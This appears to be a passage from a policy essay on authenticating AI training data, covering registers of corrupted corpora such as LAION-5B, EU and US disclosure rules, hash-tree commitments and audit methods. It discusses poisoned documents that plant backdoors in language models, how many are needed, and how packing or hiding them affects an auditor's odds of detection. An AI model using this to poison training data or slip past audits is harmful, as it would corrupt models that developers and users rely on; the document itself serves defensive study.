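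Some researchers have moved to the new version. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), for example, builds a new dataset from it. It is harder to tell which version others used. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) describes LAION-Aesthetics, a subset of attractive pictures, as widely used for training image generators. A reader who sees only that name in a paper can't tell whether the researchers had an old copy, a repaired one or a fresh one.

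A trained model is harder to repair than a list of training data. Stanford's report recommended withdrawing image generators trained on LAION-5B where feasible. The company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). A dataset may also be used to train models in unexpected fields. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) reports that PLIP, a model for medical images, was trained partly on LAION-5B. A hospital researcher using PLIP would have had no obvious reason to follow news about image generators.

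### Designing a register

Luccioni and colleagues found no central directory of withdrawn datasets, and there still doesn't appear to be one, or a register of corrupted corpora. The closest was the website Papers with Code, which put a warning on its page for Tiny Images. Other search tools copied such notices, but Meta, which owned the site, closed it in 2025. Proposals continue to appear. *Managing Retractions and their Afterlife* (Curty, 2025), for example, offers a framework for retracted research data in general.

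Luccioni and colleagues' proposal is the most developed. A dataset's creators would write a report giving the reasons for withdrawing it, a plan and timetable for doing so, a way to appeal, rules for later access and instructions for authors. A permanent identifier would link to the report, and a major conference or professional body would keep all the reports in one place. The design below borrows from this proposal and from ICLAC's register of cell lines. It differs from the proposal mainly in covering faults that the creators haven't admitted.

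Every entry needs an identifier that people will use. Bandrowski, Brush and colleagues (2015), in *The Resource Identification Initiative*, list three essential properties of RRIDs: software can read them, they are free, and they look the same in every journal. An established database issues each code, so two people can't invent different codes for the same resource. Datasets could use DOIs, the permanent codes that most journal articles have. A DOI stays fixed while the information attached to it, including a warning, can change. Luccioni and colleagues cite a finding that only about 3% of computer vision datasets had a DOI, though Hugging Face and Kaggle now issue them.

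An entry should give the hash of each affected version of a dataset, because versions with the same name and identifier can have different contents. Iris, a table of flower measurements long used in teaching, circulated for years in several versions with different numbers, so published results on it aren't necessarily comparable. A derived dataset should get its own identifier and list its parent's, as with sublines of cells.

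An entry should include enough evidence for someone else to repeat the finding. For a corpus, it should give the exact version, the affected documents or a method for finding them, and a reason for thinking they are wrong, such as an archived page that differs from the text in the corpus. Someone other than the person reporting the fault should have confirmed it. The report need not show that the fault has harmed any model, just as ICLAC doesn't ask whether a false cell line has misled anyone.

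"Vegetative electron microscopy" would fail this test for now, because the evidence against Common Crawl comes from comparing lists of sources. The curators should hold the case back until someone identifies the file, as ICLAC does with a doubtful cell line.

ICLAC lists false cell lines with no known authentic stock separately from those for which some survives. *Database of Cross-Contaminated or Misidentified Cell Lines* (Capes-Davis and Freshney, 2011), the register's predecessor, already made this distinction and mentions genuine examples of the bladder cancer line RT-4. A corpus register should likewise separate faults by whether a clean version of the corpus exists. Users should switch to the clean version if there is one. Otherwise, they need to know whether they can make one by deleting documents or whether the damage is too widespread. Corpora should be easier to repair than cell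 lines, because a developer can delete 250 documents and keep the rest, while nobody can pick the original cells out of a flask that HeLa has taken over.

A public register should list datasets withdrawn for privacy or legal reasons, such as MS-Celeb-1M, separately from corrupted ones. Otherwise, a reader might wrongly conclude that the withdrawn data were false.

A corpus register has to go beyond ICLAC's by linking each corpus to the datasets and models derived from it. A child dataset doesn't always inherit its parent's fault, since a later filter may have removed the bad documents, so each link should be labelled "affected", "not affected" or "not checked". Peng and colleagues found 41 derivatives of just three face datasets and still missed some, so curators can't be expected to find every derivative by searching. If creators recorded their parent datasets in a standard field, software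 could mark every descendant "not checked" on the day a fault was confirmed.

Anyone should be able to challenge an entry. In an invented example from Luccioni and colleagues, users of a withdrawn dataset have 30 days to object, and its creators answer within 15 days. A deadline is reasonable for a decision to withdraw a dataset, but findings of fact should stay open to challenge because better evidence can turn up years later. ICLAC accepts requests to review existing entries and has changed some. The register should keep earlier versions of a corrected entry visible, so readers can see why a 2026 paper avoided a dataset that was cleared in 2028.

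### A sample entry

LAION-5B is a good test because its history is public. It counts as corrupted in the sense used here, since its users believed that LAION had filtered out illegal material. The register code below is invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Register code | CORPUS-0001, version 1 of entry |
| Dataset and version | LAION-5B, original release; hashes of its index files |
| Fault | At most 2,236 links to suspected child sexual abuse material, 1,008 of them working in December 2023 |
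| Evidence | Stanford Internet Observatory report; LAION's match against hashes from two child protection organisations |
| Confirmed by | Stanford and LAION, using overlapping hash lists |
| List | Clean version exists |
| Advice | Use Re-LAION-5B, or delete from an old copy everything missing from it |
| Limits | Covers only material those organisations knew of by July 2024 |
| Derived datasets | LAION-Aesthetics: old copies not checked. Re-LAION-Caption 19M: built from the clean version |
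| Models | PLIP, Stable Diffusion 1.5: trained before the repair; deleting links doesn't change them |
| Details withheld | The links and their hashes |
| Appeals | None recorded |

The "confirmed by" line is weaker than it looks because Stanford and LAION relied partly on the same lists of hashes, so an error in those lists would have affected both. The "limits" line matters for the same reason. LAION calls the new dataset free of *known* links, and shortening this to "clean" in a register would overstate what has been checked.

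This entry was also unusually easy to fill in, because specialist organisations had spent years compiling lists of the material. No such list exists for poisoned text, so someone would have to find the documents before anyone could write an entry about a planted backdoor.

### Would a public list help attackers?

Naming HeLa in a register of cell lines harms nobody, but publishing a backdoor's trigger in a register of poisoned documents would let anyone use it against models already trained on the corpus. Developers couldn't remove the backdoor from those models quickly. The register could instead publish hashes of the poisoned documents. Developers would then hash their own documents the same way and delete any matches without learning the trigger. Hashes match only exact copies, and curation alters nearly every page, so the published hashes would have to be computed from the raw pages.

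Hiding harmful items among many other deletions would work less well for poisoned text. At LAION-5B's ratio of one in 29,000, hiding 250 poisoned documents would mean deleting about 7 million clean ones, or 2.8% of a corpus of 260 million. Most developers could spare that much text, but deleted text can be searched. Poisoned documents that share a trigger would stand out to anyone looking for an odd phrase that recurs among the deletions.

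The timing of disclosure can also reduce the risk. LAION complained that it heard about Stanford's findings from Bloomberg one day before publication, although the researchers had known for weeks or months. Security researchers usually tell a software maker about a flaw before they tell the public, and a register could likewise notify dataset maintainers first. Developers who download the dataset before the public notice would get the faulty version, so the delay should be short and maintainers should suspend downloads until it ends.

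Some secrecy will still be necessary, but if a register withholds its evidence, readers have to trust its curators. The curators could let a few outside reviewers examine the withheld material and publish the reviewers' names and conclusions. Attackers would still learn which of their documents had been caught, but they could learn that anyway by checking which ones were missing from the next release.

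### Could volunteers keep up?

ICLAC's volunteers took nearly two years to produce the latest version of their register, while Common Crawl releases a new version every few months. Luccioni and colleagues compare documenting Common Crawl's faults to a game of whack-a-mole. They want a well-funded conference or professional body to run the register for datasets. The closure of Papers with Code supports their proposal, because warnings posted on a site can disappear when it closes.

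Issuing identifiers and marking descendants of a faulty dataset need no expert judgement and could be almost entirely automatic, leaving curators to weigh evidence. In the RRID pilot, an author whose antibody or mouse strain wasn't in the system could submit it and see it listed about a week later. Curators could begin with the few corpora that many developers share. Six cell lines accounted for more than a third of the false ones in the *International Journal of Cancer*'s audit, and a few popular corpora probably matter just as disproportionately.

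A slow register is still useful for cell lines, because biologists keep using false lines for decades. There is less time to warn developers about a corpus, because they may train models on it within months of its release. A warning that arrives two years later can protect only the models trained after it.

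## Who could require authentication, and how would false claims be caught?

Records and registers are useful only if developers keep the records and consult the registers. Many biologists authenticated their cells only when a journal required it. Governments have the most power to require authentication of training data. The EU and California already require developers to describe their data, but neither requires developers of general-purpose models to test it for corruption. Cryptographic methods can help show which data a developer used, but not whether that data was poisoned.

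### Who has something a developer needs?

Conferences have some power over academics who create datasets, because academics need to publish. NeurIPS already takes Croissant metadata files and could also ask for the exact version of every parent dataset. But a rejected author can try another conference, just as most authors whom the *International Journal of Cancer* rejected for severe cell line problems published in another journal. Conferences have less power over companies, which can announce a model in a blog post.

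Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle could refuse datasets that come without hashes. They could also put a warning on the page of any dataset with a confirmed fault. Anyone could still publish a dataset on their own website, though fewer people would find it. Hosting sites also have no control over a corpus that a company builds and never releases.

Cloud providers, whose computers many developers rent for training, could require customers to publish a hash of their corpus before a large training run. But a customer who objected could move to a competitor, and the largest developers have their own data centres. Some cloud providers also develop language models, so their customers might not want to give them access to the data. Public computing centres are in a stronger position, because academics have few other ways to get so much computing power. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained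 the Apertus models on Alps, a Swiss research supercomputer, using up to 4,096 graphics processors. A centre like that could attach conditions to computing time, much as NIH does to grants.

Large customers could refuse to buy a model without evidence about its data. In 2025, the NSA and its partner agencies advised US government bodies and defence contractors, among others, to "strongly consider" requiring formal certification from suppliers. A developer could lose one such contract and still sell to everyone else, so the requirement would have much more effect if many large customers adopted it. Small businesses usually have to accept the developer's standard terms.

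A developer can escape a regulator only by staying out of its market, which is expensive when the market is the EU. But a regulator needs enough people to check what developers tell it. The EU's enforcement body is the AI Office, and a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate. The report recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

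### What the current rules require

The rules differ in whether they require a developer to describe its data, check that nobody has altered it, or look for corruption that was there from the start.

| Rule | Description of the data | Integrity checks | Tests for corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Required | No | No |
| EU technical documentation | Required, but not public | No | Developer must describe any measures it uses to detect unsuitable sources |
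| EU rules for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Not in the article on cybersecurity | Required "where appropriate" | Required "where appropriate" |
| California's disclosure law | Required | No | No |
| NSA guidance | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | No | No | No |

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of every general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The provider ticks one of three size ranges for its text data, the middle of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The provider must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind used in training. Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so a developer with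 a similar mixture probably wouldn't have to name it.

Providers that crawl the web themselves must also list the domains that supplied the most content, up to the top 10% of all domains crawled. Smaller companies can list fewer. If someone bought a lapsed domain and planted a few hundred pages on it, that domain would probably not make the list. Providers that used Common Crawl snapshots instead don't have to list any domains. The template has no field for hashes. It includes a question about how the provider removed illegal content, but that doesn't cover false claims that are legal, such as one about helium.

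The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether particular content went into the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duty to publish a summary has applied to new models since August 2025, and older ones have until August 2027. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report finding only five summaries by 12 January 2026. None came from a major provider, although several major providers had released new models by then.

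The AI Office couldn't punish anyone until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can now demand documents, obtain access to a model in order to evaluate it, and order corrections. The documents include a confidential technical file, which under the EU AI Act's *Annex XI* must cover the provenance of the data, how the provider cleaned and filtered it, and any measures for detecting unsuitable sources. If a provider took no such measures, the AI Office would at least learn that from the file. It could also use its access to a model to search for backdoors, though it isn't obliged to.

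The EU rule closest to a corruption test applies only to systems the law classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to have measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on their training data. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the new starting date for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's language model would have to meet this duty without being able to see most of the training data.

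California's *Civil Code section 3111* has required developers to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets since January 2026. The summary must cover twelve items, including the sources or owners of the data, the dates of collection, and whether the developer cleaned or modified the data and why. A developer could truthfully answer the question about cleaning by saying that it had removed duplicates. The law firm Crowell's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law doesn't define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism.

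The NSA guidance goes furthest, but nobody has to follow it. It recommends keeping training data in an append-only database, where people can add entries but can't change existing ones unnoticed. Everyone who revises the data should sign the revision. Before each training run, the developer should check the database's certificate, and if the check fails, stop and look for changes. Developers should also verify "as much as possible" that a dataset contains nothing malicious or inaccurate before they use it. The agencies don't prescribe precise methods for this because they consider it impractical while research on filtering is changing so fast. They suggest that suppliers describe their filters and provide test results showing how well they work.

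### Do outside audits cover training data?

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. The audits are annual and start in 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says they cover compliance with all the law's obligations. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), says they cover only the section on safety frameworks, which are developers' published plans for preventing catastrophes. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of the signed law, supports the narrower reading.

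That section lists ten subjects for a framework, and training data isn't one of them. The closest subject is protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a model, from unauthorised modification. But a poisoned web page changes the weights during ordinary training, without anyone breaking into the file. A developer could choose to cover poisoning in its framework, and the auditor would then have to check whether the developer had done what it promised.

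### Committing to a corpus before training

A developer that describes its corpus only after someone finds a fault can leave out the embarrassing part. To prevent this, the developer commits to the corpus as soon as it is finished, by building a hash tree over all the documents and publishing the root in a public log that records the date. It then can't swap any document without changing the root. The root reveals nothing useful about the documents.

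Hashing takes little computing time. A processor that hashes 500 megabytes a second would need just over half an hour for a terabyte of text, about the size of the 260-million-document corpus in the earlier examples.

An auditor can then choose positions in the tree at random and ask the developer to produce those documents, each with the neighbouring hashes that connect it to the root. Suppose the developer says the corpus contains no text from social media. If 1% of the documents do come from social media, an auditor who opens 299 documents has a 95% chance of seeing at least one that does. The developer can't prepare by cleaning up a sample in advance, because it committed to every document before it knew which ones the auditor would choose.

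The commitment has to come first because a corpus is hard to reconstruct from the finished model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that tests on a trained model can't reliably confirm or rule out that a particular record was in its training data. Outsiders can still catch some false descriptions. For example, DFRLab found that Llama completed an RT article almost word for word. If a developer said it had excluded Russian state media and its model did the same, the developer would have to explain why.

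### Proving that the developer trained on it

A developer could commit to one corpus and train on another. To detect this, an auditor can repeat some of the training. The developer saves the model's state at many points during training and records which documents came next. The auditor loads a saved state, trains on the listed documents, and checks whether the result matches the next saved state.

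Repeating everything would cost as much as the original training, so the auditor picks steps at random. If the auditor repeats a fraction f of the steps, and undeclared documents went into m different steps, the chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − f)<sup>m</sup>

Repeating 1% of the training steps gives a 92% chance of including at least one of 250 undeclared documents if each is in a different step. If the same documents were packed into ten steps, the chance would be only about 10%. But Souly and colleagues found that a model needs more poisoned examples when many of them share a batch, so an attacker who packed them together would need more documents.

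These figures assume that the auditor's computer reproduces the calculation closely enough to detect one extra document. Differences in rounding between processors can prevent this, as Liu and Tsai found when they tried to recreate compressed models. Repeating even 1% of a training run on 4,096 processors would also keep about 41 of them busy for as long as the original training took. The auditor also has to see the documents used in the repeated steps.

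A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The developer translates the training calculation into a huge set of equations, which all hold only if every step followed the declared procedure on the committed data. It then produces a short proof that it knows numbers satisfying all the equations. Many such systems check random combinations of the equations, which would almost certainly fail if even one equation were false. The developer masks the numbers, so a successful check doesn't reveal them.

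Akgül and colleagues built such a system for fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small add-on to the model. Their hash tree covers the documents and their sources, licences and processing steps. The system can also prove that the developer kept to a quota, such as a maximum share of the data from one source. It proves each training step separately and then combines the proofs into one. The equations handle only whole-number arithmetic, so the calculation is an approximation, and the resulting models had 2–3% higher perplexity.

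| Method | What the auditor has to see | Demonstrated on | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash tree | The root and any documents the auditor asks to open | Any size of corpus | About half an hour per terabyte (estimate) |
| Signed record with repeated steps (Liu and Sharma) | Nothing, if the auditor trusts a protected program to do the repeating | Model with 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
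| Zero-knowledge proof (Akgül and colleagues) | The final proof, 4–6 megabytes | LoRA fine-tuning | 17–31 seconds to prove each step, under 0.2 seconds to check the final proof |

The zero-knowledge figures are for texts of 2,048 tokens. At one such text per step, a corpus of 260 billion tokens would take 127 million steps, and proving them one after another would take roughly 70 to 125 years. A developer could divide the work among thousands of machines, but each step would also take much longer to prove, because pretraining adjusts every parameter instead of a small add-on. The paper contains a surprising amount of unrelated material on Wi-Fi sensing, and its figures are best treated as provisional until another group reproduces them.

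### Valid proofs about bad data

None of these methods checks the documents' content. If 250 poisoned documents were in the corpus when the developer built the hash tree, the commitment includes them. A repeated training step that includes one of them will match the record, and a zero-knowledge proof will correctly show that the developer trained on the listed data.

A proof about fine-tuning also leaves a gap because it starts from an existing model. Akgül and colleagues' system shows how a developer got from a public model to the released one, but not how the public model was trained. If the public model already had a backdoor, the certificate would still be valid, and in Hu and colleagues' experiments the most effective backdoor survived several stages of clean training.

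The proof can rule out late additions, such as documents that an employee slipped in after the inspectors had finished. If someone later discovers poisoned data, the developer can also use the hash tree to prove that a particular document was in the corpus. To prove that a document was absent, the developer needs a tree sorted by hash and must show that the document's hash would fall between two adjacent entries. Both proofs work only for exact copies.

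Certificates have a similar problem. The NSA guidance advises customers to ask for a formal statement that a model's data contains nothing *known* to be compromised. Because there is no public register of corrupted corpora, almost nothing is officially known to be compromised, so a developer could honestly sign the statement without checking anything. Some developers will also sign dishonestly. The *International Journal of Cancer* received forged authentication reports even though authors knew a trained person would read them.

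Reports from insiders may be the best way to catch an outright lie about a corpus. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work for AI providers to report violations, and another for companies that build on a provider's model. An employee who knew that the published summary left out a major source could report the omission, and the AI Office could then demand the technical file. Employees are much less likely to know about poisoned data that entered the corpus unnoticed from the web.

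### The secrecy objection

Developers argue that their choice of data is a valuable secret. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block California's law. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) quotes its claim that the law would "eviscerate" trade secret protections. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the company had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" and hadn't shown it was likely to win. But MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes the same order as finding "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win. xAI appealed, and in July the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) announced a brief supporting disclosure.

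According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, xAI needed to show that the information it would have to publish was a trade secret, and its argument was too abstract. That is hard to show for a high-level summary, but it would be much easier for the records that could help someone trace a poisoned document, such as every web address and filter threshold. The European Commission accepted that such detailed records could be trade secrets when it designed its template, which deliberately leaves out the exact mixture of sources.

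Copyright gives developers another reason to be vague. One purpose of the EU summary is to help copyright owners enforce their rights, so a developer that describes its sources in detail may be helping people to sue it. Publishing the whole corpus would be worse, because it would distribute copies of other people's work. Privacy is a stronger objection, since a web corpus contains names, addresses and private remarks that their authors may since have deleted. Even a list of hashes can reveal a little, because anyone who guesses a short document, such as a name with a phone number, can hash the guess and check whether that hash is in the list.

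These are good reasons not to put everything on the internet, but they don't justify refusing all inspection. The *International Journal of Cancer* asks to see original electropherograms but advises authors not to publish them. Illinois's engrossed bill similarly gives the auditor unredacted material but lets the developer insist that the auditor read it on the premises and take no copies or notes. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer or charge a fee that depends on the result. A legislature could extend these rules to training data with few changes.

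The drawback of confidential inspection is that outsiders can't repeat the auditor's work, just as they can't authenticate a cell line whose owner keeps the reference profile private. They have to trust that the auditor was competent and looked in the right places. Publishing the method, the sample size and the root of the hash tree would help, because a second auditor could later confirm that both had inspected the same corpus.

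### Closed and open corpora

The developers of fully open models avoid most of these problems by using only data that others can obtain. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained Apertus on about 15 trillion tokens from openly available sources in 1,811 languages. They released the scripts for preparing the data, the training code and copies of the models saved during training. They point out that most models described as open are only "open-weight", meaning the developer publishes the finished model but little or nothing about the data.

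Anyone with enough storage can rebuild the Apertus corpus and search it for a suspicious phrase or run a detection method developed after the model's training. The saved states also let outsiders repeat part of the training. With a closed model, they usually have only the summary and the model's answers to examine.

Open data has distortions of its own. Hernández-Cano and colleagues left out websites whose owners had blocked AI crawlers by January 2025, and they applied these blocks to older crawls too. This respects the owners' wishes, but it could also increase the share of state-controlled news in the corpus, because Li and colleagues found that independent news publishers block crawlers far more than state-controlled ones do. Researchers could measure this effect because the corpus is open.

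Publishing a corpus also doesn't guarantee that anyone inspects it. It can be public for years without anyone finding the 250 poisoned documents in it, and an attacker can study the published filters as easily as an auditor can.

A closed developer could offer some of the same benefits by answering questions about its training data. The European Commission already recommends that providers tell copyright owners, on request, whether they scraped a domain that isn't in the summary. A researcher who found a poisoned page could also ask whether it was in the corpus, and the developer could back up its answer with a proof from the hash tree.
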